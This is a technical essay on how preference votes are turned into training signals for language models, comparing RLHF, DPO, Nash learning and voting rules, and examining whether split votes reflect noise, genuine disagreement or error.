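Distortion is higher when people choose more consistently. If they never made mistakes, votes would contain no information about intensity, and Gölz and colleagues note that Borda's rule would then have infinite distortion. Mistakes provide some of this information because people make them more often when they value the two options almost equally.

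Keeping the trained model close to the reference model does not change the guarantee for Nash learning, but it can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction that uses three answers, which the following numbers illustrate. With η at 5, suppose that 97 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3 per cent value only B, at 1. In a direct vote, 71 per cent prefer A to B. But if C makes up 99 per cent of the sampled answers, A and B are almost always compared with C. B wins 3.6 per cent of those comparisons and A wins 3.2 per cent, because the 3 per cent who value B nearly always vote for it. RLHF therefore scores B above A. If the reference model almost never gives C, training that stays close to it cannot make C common and instead shifts the model from A to B. The average utility is then about 0.03, whereas always giving A would provide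 0.19.

In such constructions, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η, and it has no limit if the developer draws the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way. In all these cases, the compared answers are very different from the reference model's own. Developers often draw the answers from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be then.

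Nash learning always chooses a Condorcet winner when unconstrained, and it also has the best worst-case guarantee for average welfare, which a majoritarian might find encouraging. But distortion measures only the worst case, so a developer can't use it to tell which method gives people more of what they value on ordinary prompts. The bounds also assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which already limits how much one person's needs can count against another's.

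### Strength ratings and prices

Preference shares don't show how strongly raters prefer an answer, so some researchers have tried to collect this information separately. The easiest way is to ask raters whether they prefer an answer slightly or strongly. Some developers already ask this but discard the replies. Whitfill and Slocum object that such scales have no fixed unit, since a rating of 5 does not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. Kendall and Carey had similar doubts about opinion polls that ask people how strongly they agree.

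Whitfill and Slocum ask instead how much money a rater would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models, and a public set from Anthropic. The raters said that naming a price took them 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing an answer. The researchers then adapted DPO to minimise

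(τ × push(A, B) − w)²,

where w is the price for getting A instead of B. With many judgments on one pair, the minimum falls where the push is the average price divided by τ. Suppose 51 people would pay 10 cents for A and 49 would pay a dollar for B. The average price is then −0.44 dollars, so the push is −0.44/τ and favours B, although IPO would favour A by 0.01/τ.

Prices also help with trade-offs between prompts, which arise even with a single rater. Whitfill and Slocum proved that a method cannot always find the model a person likes best if it learns only which answers that person prefers. A model that fixes one dangerous medical error may be better than one that improves the style of two other answers, but it wins one comparison and loses two. These trade-offs occur in practice. In one DPO run, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 of 100 test prompts was higher than at the start.

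Whitfill and Slocum report that models trained with prices beat models trained on votes alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Their method's error in predicting prices held back from training was 56 per cent lower than DPO's. This shows that prices follow a pattern a model can learn, but a method trained on prices should predict them better. They also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because the distribution of prices is more peaked than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, since the prices come from many different pairs and Bradley-Terry predicts a logistic pattern only for repeated judgments of the same pair.

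Money is also a biased way to compare how much people care, because a rich person may offer more than a poor person who cares more. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation, which removes this effect but also removes any real difference in how much raters care. A rater who offers ten times as much as another on every question ends up with the same influence. This doesn't concern the researchers, because they want to learn a single developer's preferences and treat combining different people's preferences as a separate problem.

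A less demanding approach asks people only to compare their own preferences, for example by saying that they prefer A to B more than they prefer C to D. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) builds a voting rule on such statements. The rule compares preferences across people by where each one ranks among that person's own preferences, and it generalises the scoring in Borda's rule.

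### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time a rater takes could reveal intensity without extra questions. But some raters are always fast, and some prompts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore avoids comparing times between raters.

Their method first groups the comparisons by rater and sorts each group from the fastest choice to the slowest. It then trains a reward model whose score gaps should follow the same order. Suppose a rater made two choices, and the model assigns a gap of s₁ to the faster choice and s₂ to the slower one, each measured in favour of the answer the rater chose. Training maximises the probability

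e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The first factor rewards the model for giving the faster choice a large gap, both in itself and relative to the slower choice's gap. The second factor, σ(s₂), is the usual Bradley-Terry probability of the slower choice. With only one choice in a group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

In simulations where true utilities were known and response times depended on them, the method matched ordinary training with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a set of real preferences from 227 crowd workers, with four judgments on each pair of answers. They trained each version 30 times and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test for reward models.

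| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Response time | Performed poorly |
| Rater's own report ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points higher |

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response times failed because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the answers on several criteria and justify their choices, which all took time. Response times might work better in a simpler task.

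Agreement among raters, the signal that helped most, is itself a vote share. It may be a good guide to which answers are clearly better, which is what RewardBench 2 tests, but it cannot distinguish the two populations described earlier. The response-time method ranks each rater's choices only against one another, so a rater who cares intensely about everything looks the same as one who cares little about anything.

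### Asking each person twice

Most preference data do not record which votes came from the same person, but a second vote from the same person can add information. Suppose each person in the two populations above judged A and B twice, and the second choice did not depend on the first.

| | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 36% | 16% | 48% |
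| Mild majority, intense minority | 42% | 22% | 36% |

The share of votes for A is 60 per cent in both rows, but people contradict themselves less often in the second because the intense minority always chooses the same answer. People would remember their first choice if asked the same question again, so a developer would have to ask about different pairs of answers that involve the same considerations. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each person are enough to identify every type of voter and how common each type is, under mild conditions on how people's values relate to the features of answers. Another result in their survey is that asking people to pick the best of three answers provides nearly complete information under suitable conditions.

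Such data would also help a developer who cares about fairness as well as average value. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first. One vote per person cannot distinguish an indifferent group from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

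Extremely strong preferences remain hard to measure, because people with a gap of 4 already choose the same answer 98 per cent of the time. If the minority's gap were 4 instead of 10, the average gap would be about +0.15 instead of −0.70, so A would be better on average, but the figures in the second row of the table would change by only about half a point. A developer could tell the two cases apart only by trusting the exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve near 0 and 1, where it is least reliable.

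The training method would also have to change. A *Condorcet loser* is an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. Gölz and colleagues proved that extra votes from each person do not lower the minimum distortion for any method that gives such an answer no more than an equal share of the probability. RLHF and Nash learning are both methods of this kind. To benefit from the extra votes, a developer must therefore accept a model that sometimes favours an answer that a majority rejects in every head-to-head comparison.

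### Quadratic and storable votes

Two voting systems are designed to make people reveal intensity by limiting how much influence they can use. *Quadratic voting* gives each person a budget of credits and requires v² credits for v votes on one question, so the credits needed for one more vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought. If every vote is equally likely to affect the result, a person does best to buy votes until the credits needed for one more are worth as much as its benefit. The number of votes they buy is then proportional to their value gap. If credits are worth the same to everyone, adding up the votes gives the sum of the gaps. Among seven typical people in the second population, six would cast 0.85 votes each for A, or 5.1 in total, and one would cast 10 for B.

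But with a fixed budget, a credit is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose one person has gaps of 10 and 5 on two questions, and another has gaps of 1 and 0.5. With 100 credits each, both would cast about 8.9 votes on the first question and 4.5 on the second. The budget makes people set priorities and stops them from exaggerating everything at once, but it gives equal influence to people who care by very different amounts.

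*Storable votes* give each person one vote per question and let them save votes for later. Suppose 51 people disagree with 49 on ten questions. If the 49 abstain on five questions and cast two votes each on the other five, while the majority casts one vote each time, the 49 win those five by 98 to 51. This would help the permanent minorities discussed earlier if the two sides care about different questions. If both sides save their votes for the same five, the majority wins them by 102 to 98.

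Both systems assume that voters know which questions are coming and care about the results. Hired raters see whatever pairs the developer sends them and are rarely affected by the model's answers, so they have no reason to save credits for what matters most. The systems would be better suited to a panel of users who vote on a published list of contested questions.

A developer could use either kind of vote with existing training methods by treating each vote cast as one recorded comparison. The preference share would then be a share of votes instead of people. In the quadratic example, B would have about 66 per cent, and the developer would still need a transform to determine how strongly that share should influence the model.

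## Whether a 55 per cent share shows noise, disagreement or error

The views described above differ first on why people vote differently. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. All 100 may be unsure, they may want different things, or some may have made a mistake. Each explanation supports a different transform.

### Three readings of one share

If people are *wavering*, everyone finds A slightly better but judges with some random error, so each person would choose A 55 per cent of the time. The share then measures how much better A is. If the errors have the logistic form described earlier, the logit transform recovers the gap, which is 0.2 here however many people vote.

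In a *division*, 55 of 100 people reliably prefer A and the other 45 reliably prefer B. The measurement argument for the logit then fails, and the choice of rule becomes a question of fairness. A step lets the larger group prevail, the identity gives every vote the same weight, and the logit with τ at 1 mirrors the split in opinion.

In a case of *error*, one answer is right. A might give the correct dose of a medicine and B a wrong one, so the 45 people who chose B were mistaken. The vote is then evidence about a fact, and its strength depends on both how many people voted and how they split.

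List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) describes a long debate over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. If a split is read as error, the vote is a search for the right answer, and if it is read as disagreement, the vote is a way of treating people fairly. Halpern and colleagues noted that standard reward modelling treats a split as noise. Dai and Fleisig think it is reasonable to neglect the problem of combining votes only if raters don't meaningfully disagree.

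Real votes probably mix noise, disagreement and error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* models each rater as having personal values and random errors, so the overall share is an average of the raters' individual chances of choosing A. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects votes but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who voted, what mistakes they made and which criterion they applied, any of which can produce a 55 per cent share.

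### Condorcet's formula

Suppose one of two answers, A or B, is right, each voter picks the right one with probability c, and nobody's vote influences anyone else's. Suppose also that h people vote for A and k vote for B.

1. If A is right, these votes had probability c^h × (1 − c)^k.
2. If B is right, they had probability (1 − c)^h × c^k.
3. Dividing one by the other gives (c/(1 − c))^(h − k).

If A and B were equally likely to be right before the vote, this ratio is the odds that A is right. Therefore

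log-odds that A is right = (h − k) × log(c/(1 − c)).

For a given c, the chance that A is right depends only on the margin in votes, h − k. If c is 0.6, each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds that A is right by 1.5. A vote of 6 to 5 and a vote of 501 to 500 both give A a 60 per cent chance of being right, and a vote of 55 to 45 gives it a 98.3 per cent chance.

The formula comes from the same model as Condorcet's jury theorem, described earlier. Dietrich and Spiekermann write that Condorcet discovered the theorem in 1785, Laplace first proved it formally in 1812, and the economist Duncan Black later rediscovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes such theorems as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to decide well.

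List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The larger jury's verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. List also generalises the formula to cases where one answer starts out more likely to be right. If its initial probability is r, the log-odds increase by log(r/(1 − r)).

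Training has the same form, since it multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the votes. The margin h − k equals 2n(p − ½), where n is the number of votes, so the identity push (p − ½)/τ would match Condorcet's formula if

τ = 1/(2n × log(c/(1 − c))).

If c is 0.6, τ would have to be about 0.25 for 5 votes and 0.012 for 100. In practice, developers use one τ for every pair. IPO and DPO therefore push the model equally hard toward A after a vote of 55 to 45 as after one of 550 to 450, although the log-odds that A is right are ten times as large after the bigger vote.

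A model meant to be right as often as possible should always give the answer more likely to be right, just as a model meant to satisfy the most people should always give the majority's answer. The error reading therefore supports a step, but the step should apply to the final odds, not to the votes alone. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-7B split its probability 95.6 to 4.4 between two answers. If those figures were the chances that each answer was right, and c were 0.6, the less likely answer would need a lead of at least eight votes to become the likelier one.

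List argues that a large jury will almost never reach a two-thirds majority if c, each juror's chance of being right, is 0.6, even when the margin makes the answer obvious. This is because the share of votes for the right answer settles near 60 per cent as the jury grows. If a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the jury wants to be 99 per cent sure of it, a margin of 29 votes is enough, and a split of 315 to 285 exceeds that. On factual questions, a developer who discards every pair on which fewer than two thirds of raters agree could be discarding some of the best evidence.

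### Sampling error

A small sample can have a majority for A even if most of the population prefers B. To estimate this risk, we can assume that before the vote, every share of the population preferring A, from 0 to 100 per cent, was equally likely. If h of n randomly chosen people then vote for A, the chance that most of the population prefers A equals the chance of getting at most h heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 3 votes out of 5, the chance is 42/64, or about 66 per cent.

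| Votes for A and B | Chance that A is right, if c is 0.6 | Chance that most of the population prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 66% |
| 6–5 | 60% | 61% |
| 501–500 | 60% | 51% |
| 55–45 | 98.3% | 84% |
| 550–450 | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 600–400 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 507–493 | 99.7% | 67% |
| 12–0 | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Adding raters reduces sampling error under all three readings, but it does not show which reading is correct. With a million votes, a developer could be certain that 55 per cent of people choose A and still not know whether the raters were wavering, divided or mistaken.

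### Where Condorcet's assumptions fail

The formula assumes we know c. If each of 1,001 voters is right 60 per cent of the time, about 601 of them should choose the right answer, and a vote as close as 501 to 500 would happen less than once in a billion times. Someone who saw that result should doubt the 60 per cent figure rather than conclude that A is probably right.

If c is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 per cent, the chance that A is right is the figure in the last column of the table. The two calculations agree because the probability that a voter chooses A is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and A is right whenever that probability is above one half. On this assumption the unanimous jury of 12 is much more reliable than the jury that split 507 to 493, which reverses List's comparison. The share matters again because it is evidence of how competent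 the voters are. List's result is safest when c is known from other evidence, as with a medical test whose error rate doctors have measured.

The formula also assumes that voters are equally likely to choose the right answer whichever one it is. List shows that when this is false, the margin alone no longer determines how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose A is longer than B and raters like long answers. If A is right, 80 per cent choose it, but if B is right, only 55 per cent choose B. A vote for B is then stronger evidence than a vote for A, because only 20 per cent of raters choose B when A is right. After a vote of 55 to 45 for A, the odds are about a million to one that B is right. A would need nearly 64 per cent of the vote for the result to favour it.

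*When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the jury theorem to hold when voters differ in competence. The margin alone then no longer shows how likely the majority is to be right, because each vote should count in proportion to log(c/(1 − c)), where c is that voter's chance of being right. If five people who are right 60 per cent of the time choose A and one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses B, A has only a 46 per cent chance of being right.

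Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose 100 raters consist of ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group always votes the same way. A 60 to 40 result then has an effective margin of two votes, so with c at 0.6 the chance that A is right falls from 99.97 to 69 per cent. Votes can be correlated even when raters don't copy one another. If a common misconception leads most people to the wrong answer on one question in five, the majority will be wrong on those questions however many people vote, and its accuracy cannot exceed 80 per cent. A fluent but false answer could easily mislead many raters in the same way.

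### Telling the readings apart

The most direct test is to ask the same people the same question again. If everyone is wavering, with a 55 per cent chance of choosing A each time, a person's two answers will match only 50.5 per cent of the time. If people hold firm but different preferences, their answers will nearly always match. Error could produce either pattern, because a careless rater may correct a slip the second time, but a rater with a false belief will make the same mistake again.

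In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer as before in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

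A repeat rate of 68 per cent would result if each person chose their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation treats all comparisons as equally difficult and ignores ties. Such inconsistency moves vote shares closer to one half. If 58 per cent of people usually favoured A, A would get only about 55 per cent of the votes, and even a unanimous population would appear to split 80 to 20.

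AI judges are also more consistent with themselves than with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)* found that a language model agreed with itself 86 per cent of the time when asked to compare the same answers repeatedly, while different models agreed with one another 76 per cent of the time.

Someone who wavers may have no preference at all, rather than a weak one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a preference. They examined PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot replies, and found 44 cases where someone had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 57 per cent of the cases as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real opinion, and 32 per cent as *constructed preferences*,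 formed on the spot from whatever came to mind. Because they selected only inconsistent scores, these percentages do not show how common either problem is.

The logit transform converts the share of times an option is chosen into a gap in value between the options. If someone chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts because different considerations come to mind each time, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But if the answers reflect a non-attitude, meaning the person has no real preference, there is no gap in value for the transform to recover.

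Inconsistent judgements may not cancel out either. In PluriHarms, a data set of 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless raters lean one way, adding more of them would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

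Asking raters the same question again also won't show whether they understand it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may give the same answers every time. Their votes look like a disagreement over values, but clearer instructions might remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or testing whether groups respond to the same item differently.

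Raters' written reasons can help distinguish error from disagreement. If people who rejected an answer say it contains a false date, a developer can check the date, but if they say it is too long, there may be nothing to correct. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. Raters explained their choices in 44 per cent of the annotations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. That is enough to study real splits, although ten votes give only a rough estimate of a share.

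Another test is whether other facts about people predict their choices. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a simple classifier on answers to an international values survey. It identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Random wavering could not produce that accuracy, so people's values must differ systematically. However, the survey asked about topics such as family, work and religion, and people who differ on these may still agree about most chatbot answers.

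### How often raters split, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of human judgements that kept each rater's vote. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues also used, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. They found that 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

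Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging examples from each data set and recorded why raters might have disagreed. They could record more than one cause for each example.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
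| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are differences in what people want, and the researchers conclude that disagreement comes mainly from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. When two answers differ in length, for example, raters may still have disagreed because some of them were careless.

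Differences between groups of raters are also hard to separate from noise. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time.

That could mean experts and crowd workers want different things, but raters' wavering alone could also explain it. If all four raters independently chose the better answer 82 per cent of the time, with no ties, the two pairs would contradict each other in about 9 per cent of the cases where both were unanimous.

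Wavering explains another of Jha's results less well. People who judge with random error should disagree more when two answers are close in quality. But the experts' majority differed from the crowd's on 48 per cent of comparisons between closely matched models and 51 per cent of those between models far apart. This is only weak evidence, because a good model can give a poor answer to a particular prompt.

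The data may also understate how much users disagree over values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found wide differences within every country over whether answers should express traditional or secular values, and stress security or self-expression. But when the researchers sampled sets of four answers from one language model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer with traditional values. In the other sets, people who would have wanted such an answer had to choose on other grounds, perhaps length or style. A 55 per cent share in such data can therefore reflect wavering over style and fail to record users' disagreement over values.

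The researchers reduced this problem by telling the model to write four answers that represented diverse values, which raised the figure for traditional values from 15 to 60 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether people disagree about values therefore has to show them answers that differ in values.

### What reward models learn from split votes

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it has no way to distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version it predicts an average, m, and a spread, s, and it takes the share preferring A to B to be

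Φ((m(A) − m(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 55 per cent share then means that the gap between the averages is about 0.13 times the combined spread. The gap could be small because nobody cares much, or large but hidden by wide disagreement. The model has to work out which from how each answer fares in other comparisons.

The spread would remain even with unlimited votes, so it is not sampling error. It can widen because voters waver, hold different values or use different criteria, so it doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

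To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic data set in which raters judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They measured the fraction of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. This fraction was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness votes, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method detected a conflict between the two criteria without labels showing which one applied to each vote.

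They then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model did so 25 per cent of the time. A version that predicted a full distribution of scores, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time. It predicted which answers people found helpful with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

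Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores show when raters disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models with eight billion parameters, some on majority labels and some on every vote, and measured the gap between the two responses' scores on 500 new pairs from each data set. The gaps were about as large on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed.

They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a smaller gap to a randomly chosen split pair than to a randomly chosen agreed pair. A model that guesses at random would score 0.5.

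| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, new loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Training on every vote made the model less decisive, even on pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, its average predicted share for the answer it favoured fell from 79 to 67 per cent. Raw votes preserve a 55 per cent share in the data, but a reward model scoring a new pair may still predict a large majority. In that case, the error in the predicted share matters more than the choice between the identity and the logit.

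The new loss in the last row also uses ties and the strength of each rater's preference, and it accounts for people judging similar answers similarly. The model trained with it predicted which answer raters preferred about as accurately as the ordinary models. But an AUROC of 0.615 means it ranks a split pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order almost 40 per cent of the time, so a developer who needs to know whether people disagree about a particular question still has to ask several people.

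## Which rule suits questions on which values conflict

Even when a developer has asked enough people about a question to be confident that they disagree, and carelessness does not explain the split, the developer must still decide how the model should answer.

### What makes a question contested

People who know the relevant facts still disagree on a contested value question, more data would not settle it, and the losing side gives up something important. One example is whether the law should allow assisted dying. Research can show how many patients would ask for it and how often relatives pressure them. But people who accept the same figures may still disagree about how to weigh a patient's freedom to choose against the risk of pressure.

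A disagreement about which of two jokes is funnier would also remain after more data was collected, but little is at stake. A disagreement about the correct dose of a medicine can be settled by checking the evidence. Many political questions combine facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear, which economists can estimate, and partly on how much a lost job should count against higher pay for everyone else. A model can present the evidence on job losses plainly and still treat the trade-off as contested.

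An answer that a single user dislikes does that user little harm. A model that argues one side of a question to millions of people can do more harm, because it may influence a law that also affects people who never use it.

### One case with three answers

Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the question about assisted dying: one in favor, one against, and a balanced one that sets out both sides.

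| People | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | For | Balanced | Against |
| 42 | Against | Balanced | For |
| 7 | Balanced | For | Against |
| 6 | Balanced | Against | For |

The "for" answer beats the "against" answer by 52 to 48. The balanced answer beats "for" by 55 to 45 and "against" by 58 to 42, so it is the Condorcet winner, although only 13 people put it first.

The next table shows the results of Azar and colleagues' general objective with τ set to 0.1, a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, and comparison answers drawn evenly from all three. The last row instead shows a model that gives each answer as often as people rank it first. The final two columns show how often a randomly chosen person would get the answer they ranked first or last.

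| Rule | Balanced | For | Against | Gets first choice | Gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 96% | 3% | 0.1% | 14% | 2% |
| Logit | 86% | 10% | 4% | 17% | 7% |
| Identity | 49% | 29% | 23% | 29% | 26% |
| Mirroring first choices | 13% | 45% | 42% | 40% | 43% |

The step transform was the harshest rule for a large minority when there were only two answers, but here it almost never gives anyone their last choice, because the answer that wins every contest is a compromise. Mirroring gives people their favourite answer nearly three times as often as the step transform does, but it also gives 43 per cent of them their least favourite.

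Whether the step transform or mirroring is better depends on how much people value the balanced answer, which rankings do not measure. Suppose a person's first choice is worth 1, their second choice s and their last choice 0. The step transform gives people more value on average than mirroring if s is above about 0.38. If most people on both sides see the balanced answer as hardly better than their opponents' case, mirroring is better.

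A developer who has only pairwise votes cannot match the shares of first choices exactly. Kim and colleagues' rule, which is based on each answer's lowest share of the vote in any pairing, would give the balanced answer 39 per cent of the time, the "for" answer 32 per cent and the "against" answer 30 per cent.

### How much depends on the answers offered

If the developer removes the balanced answer, the same 100 people divide 52 to 48.

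| Rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Logit | 69% | 31% |
| Identity | 55% | 45% |
| Mirroring first choices | 52% | 48% |

Under the step transform, "for" rises from 3 to 99.3 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. The model now gives 48 per cent of people their last choice, up from 2 per cent. The results change much less under the identity transform, which would be the safer choice for a developer who could not be sure that raters had been offered a balanced answer.

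Developers often cannot be sure that the answers they sample represent the competing values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets of answers sampled from one model seldom include one that expresses traditional values. A preference data set on assisted dying might contain only answers that lean one way, and no transform can promote an answer that the model never generated.

The quality of the balanced answer matters too. Suppose it is so vague that six of the 42 people who put "against" first would rather read an honest case for the other side. "For" then beats the balanced answer by 51 to 49, and under the step transform the two swap shares, with "for" getting 96 per cent and the balanced answer 3. The balanced answer still comes first under the other two transforms, with 59 per cent under logit and 41 per cent under identity.

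The balanced answer does better than "for" against every possible rival. Against a balanced answer, it gets 50 per cent and "for" gets 45; against "for", they get 55 and 50; and against "against", they get 58 and 52. The balanced answer therefore has the higher average under any of the three transforms, however often the developer samples each rival, so sampling frequency matters less here than in some earlier examples.

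### Ignoring narrow majorities

Another option is to ignore majorities below some threshold, such as 60 per cent. The transform is then ½ for any share between 40 and 60 per cent, 1 at 60 or above, and 0 at 40 or below. All three contests in the example fall between 40 and 60 per cent, so they count as ties and the trained model is identical to the reference model.

One argument for such a supermajority rule is that it limits how many people can be outvoted. A change in the model's behaviour may go against 49 people in 100 under simple majority rule, but no more than 40 under a 60 per cent rule. Another argument is that it keeps the model's behaviour more stable. A developer who retrains a model several times a year on fresh votes would not want its position on assisted dying to reverse whenever support fell from 51 per cent to 49.

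Requiring a supermajority also prevents some voting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any one person's ranking can agree with at most two of these three results, so the three winning shares average at most two thirds and cannot all exceed it. A threshold above two thirds therefore rules out cycles among three answers, but a 60 per cent threshold does not. By the same reasoning, ruling out cycles among ten answers requires a threshold above 90 per cent.

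The arguments about losing and stability support a 60 per cent rule less than they seem to. The rule does not help a permanent minority of 10 per cent, and it moves the sudden jump instead of removing it. With two answers, a reference model that gives each equally often, and τ at 0.1, the trained model gives answer A half the time when 59 per cent prefer it and 99.3 per cent of the time when 60 per cent do. A gentler rule could make the push toward the majority's answer grow gradually from zero above the threshold.

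A fixed percentage also doesn't account for the number of raters. If the population is evenly divided, one answer will get at least 60 per cent of the vote about 75 per cent of the time with ten raters, but only about 6 per cent of the time with 100. A developer who wants to guard against chance results should set the threshold according to the number of raters.

The main objection to supermajority rules is that they favour the status quo, which in preference training is the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the answer for assisted dying 80 per cent of the time, the balanced answer 15 per cent and the answer against it 5 per cent. With τ at 0.1, the votes in the example would raise the balanced answer from 15 per cent to 84 under the step transform, 61 under the logit and 23 under the identity. Under the 60 per cent rule it would stay at 15, although majorities prefer it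 to each of the other two.

The objection that a supermajority rule favours the status quo is stronger when the status quo is a reference model than when it is a constitution. Defenders of supermajorities for constitutions can say that people have planned their lives around the existing law, or that an earlier majority approved it. Neither defence fits a reference model very well, because its leanings come from the text and demonstrations that engineers trained it on, and they may change with the next version without anyone voting.

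A developer could answer this objection by training the model to give a balanced answer whenever neither side reaches 60 per cent. But the balanced answer would then have the advantage the reference model had, because it would be the default without needing any votes. In the version where the balanced answer is vague, the model would give it even though a majority preferred the case for assisted dying.

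### How a threshold breaks the Condorcet condition

A threshold rule also fails the Condorcet condition. Shi and colleagues proved that Nash learning is guaranteed to pick a Condorcet winner only if every losing share scores less than a tie. Under the 60 per cent rule, a share of 45 per cent scores the same as a tie. Every contest in the example is therefore a draw, so without a penalty any mixture of the three answers is a solution, including always arguing against assisted dying.

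The rule can even raise the probability of an answer that loses to another by the most. Suppose 35 people rank the answers for, balanced, against; 10 rank them for, against, balanced; 20 rank them balanced, for, against; and 35 rank them against, balanced, for. The balanced answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45, and "for" beats "against" by 65 to 35. Only the last result passes the threshold, so neither of the balanced answer's wins counts. With an even reference model and τ at 0.1, the general objective gives "for" 82 per cent of the time, the balanced answer 15 per cent and "against" 3 per cent.

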